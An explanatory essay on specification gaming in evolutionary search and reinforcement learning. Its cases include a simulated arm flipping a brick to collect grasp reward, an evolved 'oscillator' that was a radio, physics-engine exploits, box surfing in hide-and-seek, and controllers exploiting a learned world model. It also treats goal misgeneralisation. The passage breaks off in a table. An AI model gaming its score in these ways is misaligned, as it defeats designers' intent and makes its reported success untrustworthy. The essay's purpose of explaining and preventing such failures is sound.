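# Why training by repeated trial can converge on unintended solutions

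## How a score directs trial-and-error training

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for building computer systems by repeated trial. In both, an engineer writes a program that tries many ways of behaving, gives each attempt a numerical score, and makes behaviour that scored better more common in later attempts. The engineer does not specify how to perform the task. Practitioners call the score fitness in evolutionary search and reward in reinforcement learning. Engineers have used evolutionary methods since the 1960s for tasks such as machine design, scheduling and robot movement. Reinforcement learning produced the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and developers now use it to improve language models at mathematics and coding.

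Both families also have a long record of producing solutions that their designers did not want, in which the score rises but the task is not done. A small robotics project from 2017 illustrates most of the reasons this happens.

### A brick turned upside down

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. During development, one version of the agent (the program that acts and learns) learned to flip the first brick over instead of stacking it. The final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

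*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells the episode for a wider audience. In this version, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent could raise that face by placing the red block on the blue one or, much more easily, by turning the red block upside down.

In the original account, Popov and colleagues write that the agent flipped the brick because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point". Their published reward tests for a grasp by checking whether the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that only an arm holding the brick could put it there. That reasoning is sound for a point near the centre of the brick but fails for a point on the underside, because a flip raises that point with nothing holding the brick. In both accounts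 the cause is a height measured at the wrong place, but they differ on whether the reward was supposed to detect a grasp or a finished stack.

### Trial, score, update

Each attempt, or episode, in the stacking project lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. At every step, the agent's policy took in the joint angles and the positions of both bricks and output velocities for the nine joints of the arm and fingers. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This network output a single action rather than a set of probabilities, and the program added random noise so that attempts differed. Separate code then computed the reward for that step. The program stored a record of each step and used these records to train a second network to predict how much reward would follow a given action in a given situation. It then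 adjusted the policy towards actions with higher predicted reward, and the arm continued with the updated policy.

An evolutionary version of the project would keep a population of, say, a hundred controllers, run each one through a few episodes and add up its score. In the next step, called selection, higher-scoring controllers leave more copies and low scorers drop out. The copies carry small random changes or mix the settings of two parents, and the new generation goes through the same trial. Selection uses only the total score, so a controller that scored well gets credit for everything it did, including movements that made no difference. Reinforcement learning keeps track of which action came before which reward, so it needs fewer trials on many problems.

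Evolution and reinforcement learning differ, but both produce varied attempts, score them, make what scored well more likely, and repeat. A selection equation describes this process exactly for evolution. In much of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient plays the same role by making actions more probable when above-average reward follows them.

Popov and colleagues do not report the history of that run, but it is easy to guess how the flip took hold. Early in training the arm moves more or less at random and occasionally knocks the brick over, which raises the badly placed reference point and earns a reward. The update makes the movements that led to the reward slightly more probable, so the arm flips the brick more often, and quicker flips earn more reward. Picking the brick up would also earn the reward, but the fingers must close around it before the arm rises, and random movement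 rarely does both in that order. The program only compares numbers and never checks whether a flip is a grasp.

### Where the designer's intention gets in

The instruction to stack one brick on the other appears in the paper, but the training program contains no equivalent. The designers' goal could influence the result only through the score, the environment where the attempts took place, and the starting point of the search.

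Designers also express their intentions through the environment. In the stacking project, it included the simulated physics, the length of an episode and the list of things the agent could observe, such as the distances between the bricks and the gripper. When Popov and colleagues left those distances out, the agent needed two to three times as many steps to learn. Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the task specification because a false assumption about how the simulated world works can misdescribe the task as badly as a faulty reward does.

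The effect of the starting point was larger still. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, an agent that began each episode with both bricks on the table never learned the task. The team then kept that reward, shortened the training episodes, and began them at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. Now every training run learned to stack within a million steps. The reward had not changed at all. The designers had passed in their knowledge of what success looks like by choosing where the agent began. (The starting point can also be the policy itself. Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model begin with a network that has already learned from a huge body of text.)

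The failed run with the all-or-nothing reward also explains why anyone uses a score other than the result itself. If random attempts never succeed, they all score zero, and the update has no basis for favoring one over another. Popov's team therefore rewarded partial progress: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for the finished stack, with rewards that grew smoothly as the hand neared the brick and the held brick neared its place. From the ordinary starting position, only this full set of rewards led to stacking. Simpler sets got the agent as far as grasping. Textbooks nevertheless advise rewarding only the result, because a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

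Rewards for partial progress are proxies, which are scores that stand in for an intended outcome the designer cannot measure directly or often enough. A strategy (any way of behaving that the search can produce and score) may score highly on the proxy without producing the intended outcome. Such a strategy is an exploit, and learning or using exploits is reward hacking. Krakovna and her co-authors prefer the term specification gaming. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

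The designers could have prevented the flip by writing a better measure. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once somebody has seen the flip, but the same reward produced several other surprises, even though the task involved only one arm and two blocks. Popov and colleagues also got an agent that gripped the block in a way unsuitable for stacking, and another that never stacked because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

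The project was not unusual. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who ran evolutionary searches inside computers, a practice called *digital evolution*. According to the paper, these searches probably surprise people most often by selecting for something other than what the experimenters intended. The anecdotes can't show how often this happens, because researchers don't usually write up runs in which nothing odd happened, but they show that the problem long predates current AI systems.

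### Other ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

A robot can fail to stack bricks for quite different reasons. When the robot flipped the brick, the score was faulty and training succeeded in raising it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective does not capture what the designers intended. Goal misspecification is the subject here.

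The run with the all-or-nothing reward had the opposite problem, because its score described the task well but the search could not raise it. Better exploration or better starting states can fix that, but they can't fix a faulty score, and a stronger search may do more damage with one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poorer algorithm would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended result.

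Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from reward hacking. The score is right and the search raises it, but the system learns a goal that departs from the score in new situations. Suppose the second brick had been in the same corner of the table in every training episode. An agent could have earned full reward by learning to put the first brick in that corner, and the mistake would have been noticed only when somebody moved the second brick.

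*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect in a trained agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a second bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. The reward had been correct throughout, since it was given only for visiting spheres in the right order. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. They do not count that as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had lost its competence as well as its goal. Under their definition, the system must still be capable of the intended task but behave consistently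 with a different one. It does not need to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies also differ. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained in episodes of only 25 steps almost always had monsters around, and when it later ran for 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Training episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem because they included stretches without monsters. Such variety would not have helped the arm that flipped its brick, because the faulty reference point would have rewarded a flip in every new situation. Making an agent more skilled in general doesn't reliably help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans ahead using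 a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the world makes the policy pursue the wrong goal more competently.

In practice, these failures can usually be told apart by the score. It is high while an exploit is running and stays low throughout a failed search. Under goal misgeneralisation, it is high in training and falls once the situation changes, even though the scoring rule is the same. The failures can also overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from it.

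### Unexpected methods with wanted results

A surprising solution does not necessarily mean that training failed. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move, now famous as Move 37, that professionals took for a mistake. Players learn to make this kind of approach on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, tells the story in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such accounts from across machine learning, and adds that Go players now regard the idea as reasonable.

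Nobody at DeepMind planned Move 37 or the flipped brick, but the two scores measured different things. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was what its designers wanted, so an unexpected way to earn the reward was still a success. The grasping reward, by contrast, measured the height of a point on a brick. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. The two DeepMind cases support this argument, because in both, training made whatever had scored well more common.

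Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say that they have no objective way to draw the line. They also observe that whether a solution is desirable depends on the purpose. Someone testing a learning algorithm may welcome the flip as evidence that the algorithm can find novel ways to earn reward, but the flip is useless to someone who wants stacked bricks.

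### The highest-scoring strategy, whatever it is

Trial-and-error training does not always find the highest-scoring strategy, although people often explain it as if it does. If it always did, a designer could predict the outcome from the score and the environment alone, and every exploit that outscored the intended solution would eventually appear.

The flipped brick is a poor example of an unintended solution outscoring the intended one. In the published reward, a lifted brick earned 0.25 per step and a finished stack earned 1. If flipping a brick earned the same reward as lifting it, an agent that flipped its brick at once and kept collecting the reward for all 150 steps could total at most 37.5, whereas the controllers that reliably stacked the bricks totalled more than 100. Popov and colleagues do not give the exact reward in force when the flip appeared, so the comparison is only suggestive.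 On these figures, though, stacking would have scored far higher, and the search settled on flipping because it was easier to find.

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that although the formal objective is an optimal strategy, continued improvement usually matters more in practice than reaching that optimum. A search that only improves on its own attempts can stop at an exploit with a mediocre score, or miss a high-scoring one because no attempt came near it. The cases, from the evolved circuits of the 1990s to the language models of 2026, include some where the short rule holds and some where it is too strong.

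## Evolved circuits that used the physics around them

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit, testing every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how the search produced a working circuit by a method no engineer would have chosen. A few years later, a similar search at the same university was meant to produce an oscillator, but some of the circuits it produced were radio receivers.

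### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbouring cells it takes input from, so software can turn the chip into a different circuit in moments.

The circuit's input was a square wave, a voltage that flips between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its output was supposed to be 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied none of these. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, around a hundred thousand times faster than the waves the circuit had to distinguish, and many people thought the task could not be done.

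Thompson gave the search a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits specified the hundred cells and their connections, and the search began with 50 random strings. In every generation, it kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string producing twice as many offspring on average as the middle one. Most offspring combined the strings of two parents, and each offspring also received an average of 2.7 random mutations.

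To score a circuit, the equipment played it ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the average totals for the two tones, regardless of which was higher.

Thompson had to revise the scoring before the search made progress. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and it failed because it did not reward small improvements. In the version based on average voltage, a circuit that wires its input directly to its output should score zero, since a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so these useless circuits scored a little above zero and the search got stuck on them. Thompson rescaled the two averages until a plain wire scored zero.

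In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts, and its score came from noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, the output was almost steady for the 1 kHz tone, but it still copied the 10 kHz one. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

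The waveforms from intermediate stages of the search would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The chip's makers intended each cell to settle at 0 or 1, so that engineers could treat it as a logic gate and ignore the transistors inside. The score did not reward settling at 0 or 1, so the search kept any transistor behavior that improved the score.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wiring back from the output, which ruled out about half the grid, and then had a program hold as many cells as it could at constant values without hurting performance. By his count the circuit used only 32 cells. Some cells mattered even though no path of wires led from them to the output. One had an output that, in his words, "doesn't go anywhere", yet holding it constant badly hurt the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through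 the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Later probing partly supported him by showing that the unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose exact delays are critical. More strangely, all activity in the circuit stops soon after each high pulse begins, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end the output is correct for the pulse's length. Some physical property of the chip must change with the length of the pulse while no signal is moving. The best guess is a slow build-up or loss of stray electric charge, but neither simulations of the circuit nor a copy built from separate components reproduced the effect.

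### One chip, one range of temperatures

A circuit that relies on stray physical effects may stop working when those effects change. During the search, the chip's case stayed between about 26 and 36 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the two tones flickered a small fraction of the time.

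He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Other evolved circuits have worked much less well when moved to another chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, though it recovered once the chip cooled.

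As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of them. A circuit that depended on the quirks of one chip would then score badly. He was hopeful but not certain that this would work, because no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions.

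### An oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regularly repeating signal. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them. He used a circuit board with ten transistors and about 1,500 electronic switches, and the search set which switches were closed.

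Transistors oscillate only under quite precise conditions, and random wiring almost never meets them. Preliminary runs that rewarded only genuine oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise, to give the search something to build on. The resulting fitness function was:

score = a + k × (lowest f ÷ highest f) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|)

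Here *a* is the amplitude (strength) of the output signal. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness and equals 1 if the frequency never changes. The last bracket rewards an average frequency, *f*, close to the target and is largest at exactly 25 kHz. The constant *k* converts frequency into a voltage. For frequencies of 60 Hz or less, only the amplitude counted, because Layzell did not want the 50 Hz hum of the British mains to be mistaken for oscillation.

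The equipment waited 5 milliseconds for each circuit to settle, then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. Each circuit's frequency and steadiness were therefore judged from only 2 milliseconds of signal, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency was unstable. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch with a very high resistance kept the signal from draining away.

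A radio could score so well because amplitude was the only part of the fitness function on which a weak signal clearly did worse. The computers' signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn credit for a stable frequency, and the equipment could read the frequency of any signal above 10 millivolts. Suppose, for illustration, that every term in the score is counted in volts. The equipment converted 25 kHz into 3 volts, so a real oscillator that just reached 100 millivolts would score 3.10. A radio with a 30-millivolt signal that happened to read as a steady 25 kHz would score 3.03, about 2% less.

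A longer test would have caught the jumping frequency if the score still measured steadiness. Whitley and colleagues counted pulses over a full second and rewarded circuits for getting close to the right number. Their best circuit earned the maximum score even though its pulses came at irregular intervals, and repeat counts were off by as much as 100 Hz.

### Doing the task and only appearing to

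Thompson's circuit and the radio both depended on effects that nobody had planned to use, but Thompson's circuit still told two tones apart, as he wanted. Layzell wanted a circuit that generated a signal, and the radio only amplified one that computers in the room were already emitting. If they had been switched off, it would have had no signal to pass on.

Thompson's score compared the circuit's responses to the two tones, and after he had dealt with the plain wires, it was hard for a circuit to score well without telling the tones apart. Layzell's score measured the strength, steadiness and frequency of an output. An oscillator can produce an output with the right values, but so can an amplifier that picks up a suitable signal nearby.

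Whether Thompson succeeded depends on how broadly one defines the task. A manufacturer would want the circuit to work on every chip and in any ordinary weather, but the score measured neither. Thompson called this kind of over-specialisation the outstanding problem with his approach.

### More physics than anyone listed

The radio was one of several such surprises in Layzell's experiments. Some earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the true oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. Reloading the circuit restored the oscillation whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in their original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

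Bird, Layzell and colleagues argue in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that physical experiments and simulations differ in a basic way: which effects the search can use. The author of a simulation models only what seems relevant, because modelling everything would take far too much computing. A circuit evolved in a simulation without radio waves can't become a radio, though it may still exploit errors in the simulator. On a laboratory bench, the search can use any physical effect that can change the output, whether or not anyone has thought of it, including the effects of equipment that no designer would have listed as a component, such as an oscilloscope or a soldering iron.

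This can be a good reason to work with real hardware. Bird and Layzell were interested in how new kinds of sensor arise, and the radio was a success for that purpose. They compare it with a device built in 1958 by Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, in which metal threads grew between electrodes in a chemical solution. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more electric current, and in about half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman concluded from Thompson's circuit that the same approach should work in materials other than silicon, and they used it to make a tone discriminator out of a liquid crystal display. They also acknowledge that engineers can't easily design around effects they don't understand.

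### How selection spreads a strategy

A simple equation shows how a strategy such as the radio takes over a population. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of the population that uses strategy *s*, and let *w*(*s*) be the fitness of that strategy. Let *W* be the average fitness of the whole population. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their fitness, the share in the next generation is:

p'(s) = p(s)w(s)/W

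In the equation, a strategy gains share if it scores above the average and loses share if it scores below, regardless of why it got that score.

If 1% of the candidates in a population use an exploit with a fitness of 0.9 and the rest use the intended solution, with a fitness of 0.6, the average fitness is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.603. After one generation, the exploit's share is 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ 0.603, or about 1.5%.

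The odds, meaning the exploit's share divided by the intended solution's share, are easier to follow. Both shares are divided by the same *W*, so it cancels, and each generation multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the exploit passes half the population when 1.5ⁿ exceeds 99, where *n* is the number of generations. This takes 12 generations, or 18 if the exploit starts with a 0.1% share.

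| Generation | Exploit's share, starting from 1% | Exploit's share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 10% | 1% |
| 12 | 57% | 11% |
| 18 | 94% | 60% |
| 24 | 99% | 94% |

Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start delays it by only about six generations, though in policy-gradient learning a rare start can cause a much longer delay. Meanwhile, average fitness climbs from 0.6 towards 0.9, so anyone who watches only the average will see what looks like steady progress on the task. Layzell discovered the radios by looking at their output on an oscilloscope.

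Thompson and Layzell both selected by rank, so the equation with raw scores simplifies what they did. Selecting by rank can spread an exploit even faster than selecting by raw score. Under Thompson's rule, the best circuit had two offspring on average, the middle one had one and the worst had none. If copying were exact and chance played no part, a single circuit with an exploit in a population of 50 would spread to more than half the population in six generations. This would happen however small its lead was, as long as the measurements were accurate enough to rank it first.

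### Mutation, small populations and luck

The equation only redistributes shares among strategies already present, so an unused strategy stays at zero until mutation or mixing produces it. In Thompson's experiment, the population became nearly uniform before its scores began to rise, so it mostly searched among close variants of a single circuit. Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, suggest that mutations with no effect on the score may have been crucial because they let the population drift far enough to bring a better circuit within reach. The same drift could just as easily bring an exploit within reach.

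Mutation also damages strategies that already work. At an average of 2.7 mutations per string, only about 7% of strings would escape mutation, so a circuit can spread only if it tolerates most small changes. Suppose that 95% of copies of the intended solution still work after mutation but only 60% of copies of the exploit do, and that broken copies score too little to matter. The odds are then multiplied each generation by (0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95), or about 0.95, and the exploit slowly disappears despite its higher score. Thompson thought this kind of pressure might explain why his circuit used so few cells, since mutation is less likely to break a circuit with fewer working parts.

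Luck also matters in a small population. A new strategy usually begins as a single copy, and if the program draws parents at random in proportion to fitness, it may never draw that one. In the example, where the exploit starts as one of 50 candidates, it has about a 22% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation. Its line has a roughly 40% chance of dying out at some point before it becomes common. If its advantage were 5% instead of 50%, more than nine in ten such lines would die out.

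Thompson and Layzell both reduced this risk by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. This protects the highest-scoring candidate, whether it is an exploit or a real solution, unless noise in a later measurement puts another candidate ahead. It doesn't protect promising circuits that haven't yet scored highest, or affect which useful mutation appears first. Such chance differences may explain why only half of Layzell's runs produced working oscillators, even though they all used the same scoring method and equipment.

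## Evolved creatures and game-playing agents that exploited simulator errors

Most simulated worlds run on a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. It advances time in small steps and uses approximations to save computing, so its results differ slightly from real physics. The training program bases the score on those results, including the errors.

### Creatures that fell, twitched and shook

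In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with joints controlled by small neural networks. The search altered both the body and the network. Populations typically held 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. The creatures are still among the best-known products of digital evolution, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes early runs that went wrong.

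Sims scored walking by a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. When a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height, so a body twice as tall covers twice the distance. A mutation that lengthens a block therefore raises the score immediately, whereas walking needs several joints to move in the right order.

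Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before the test. The simulator ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and scoring began only then. This removed the potential energy of the starting pose for bodies of any shape, whereas a ban on tall bodies would still have let shorter ones fall over.

Swimming creatures were also scored on speed, and some swam impossibly fast by twitching small body parts. The simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, the simplest step-by-step method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. It worked well for ordinary movements, but errors built up in fast ones.

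A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how such errors can turn into energy. In reality its energy never changes. Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by:

1 + h²ω²

Here *h* is the length of a step in seconds and *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. With 300 steps a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 14% in energy every second. At five swings a second, its energy grows about 26-fold every second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring and were slowed by the simulated water, but the formula shows why a fast twitch gained far more from the error than slow paddling did. The simulator Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step length accordingly.

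The jumping creatures exposed a fault in the collision code. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the engine threw it into the air. Sims patched that too, and later creatures moved according to the laws of physics.

In a later project, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer, less precise time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution could therefore lower the simulation's accuracy by changing the body, and it produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, changed the time-step calculation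 and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

A solution that exploits a simulator error may be terrible in reality. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring programs higher when they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Some of the programs applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator registered no stress and gave a perfect score.

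### What happens after a repair

Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump in a different simulator and had to revise how he scored them. He first used the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced small jumpers, but occasionally a creature evolved into a tall tower that never moved.

Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Krcah watched them and saw that they had a large head on a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block that had started lowest, high into the air.

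Sims scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the program rechecks which part is lowest at every moment, a pole-shaped creature that topples scores very little, because its top comes down as its bottom goes up.

Krcah's second score removed the reward for standing still, but the search could still use anything else that raised the score. The selection equation for evolved populations shows why that is the usual result. Suppose 90% of a population uses an exploit with a fitness of 0.9, 9% uses a second exploit with a fitness of 0.7, and 1% uses the intended solution, with a fitness of 0.6. If the designer changes the score so that the first exploit earns zero, the average fitness drops to 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.069, and the second exploit's share of the next generation is 0.063 ÷ 0.069, or about 91%.

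The repair did not change how the second exploit competes with the intended solution, so each generation still multiplies the odds in the exploit's favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.6. The intended solution takes over only when the designer has dealt with every higher-scoring exploit that the search can reach. Restarting the search may change the order in which it finds solutions, but the new score still favours any exploit that the repair missed.

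William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested energy model to score candidates. The search put all the atoms at a single point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the team ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria needed three attempts at an experiment on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they adapt to high mutation rates without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received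 those inputs.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Finally, he tracked copying speeds in the normal environment along each line of descent and deleted any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This worked, probably because doing well in a separate test no longer helped.

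### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which opponents, as well as designers, blocked strategies that had been working. The team, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place.

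At each time step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. Each game lasted 240 steps, and nobody earned anything during the first 96, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could prepare. The reward did not depend directly on boxes or ramps. Both teams learned by a policy-gradient method while playing against each other, and six strategies appeared in turn.

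| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding boxes to the forts | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | Later still |

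These figures are rounded, and the process varies. For the default set-up, Baker and colleagues also report that the hiders learned to lock away the ramps after 132.3 million games.

The fifth strategy, which the team called box surfing, depended on a flaw in the simulated physics. A seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, grabbed it and rode it to the fort. This worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box it had grabbed moved with it. A real person standing on a crate can't drag it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards.

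The hiders locked the ramps away, which blocked the seekers' strategy much as a designer's repair blocks an exploit. Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last stage, but some 270 million games later the seekers were surfing on boxes. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the forts but not the surfing. The hiders responded by locking the boxes, but this was only partly effective. One or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and their average reward kept falling.

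The paper counts surfing among its six strategies and also lists it as an unwanted exploit of the environment. Both descriptions are reasonable, because surfing let the seekers see the hiders, which the reward was designed to encourage, but the designers had not meant to allow it.

The designers had to fix other exploits. OpenAI says in its account of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to use an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several examples. When agents were not penalised for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, which kept them hidden without a fort. The penalty of −10 for going outside the square makes this a losing strategy. Hiders also got ramps out of the arena by exploiting errors in how the engine handled contact between objects, and seekers launched themselves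 upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects out of the arena, which would discourage the ramp trick.

A penalty can also change how agents carry out an exploit without eliminating it. In another version of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

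This version already penalised hiders for going too near the walls after the preparation phase, to keep them close to the food. Baker and colleagues also tried removing the penalty and extending it. Without it, the hiders learned the trapping strategy after 35 billion samples of experience, half as many as before, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders took 140 billion samples to learn a more elaborate version of the strategy, in which they kept to the centre and used a long box to push the seekers from a distance.

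### A neural network in place of the game

Programmers wrote the physics engines behind these exploits, but in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a simulator that was itself a neural network. The real environment was a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

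The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use the current situation and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, so it could stand in for the game. An evolutionary search then set the 1,088 parameters of a small controller, which played only in this simulated game until the researchers moved it to the real one.

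In early experiments, the search found controllers that moved so that the model's monsters never fired during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither is possible in the real game. The model was trained on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reached. The search favoured controllers that reached situations where these errors kept them alive. Ha and Schmidhuber also point out that the controller received the model's internal state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

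The model assigned probabilities to possible next moments, and the program drew one at random. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after ± show the spread of the scores.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
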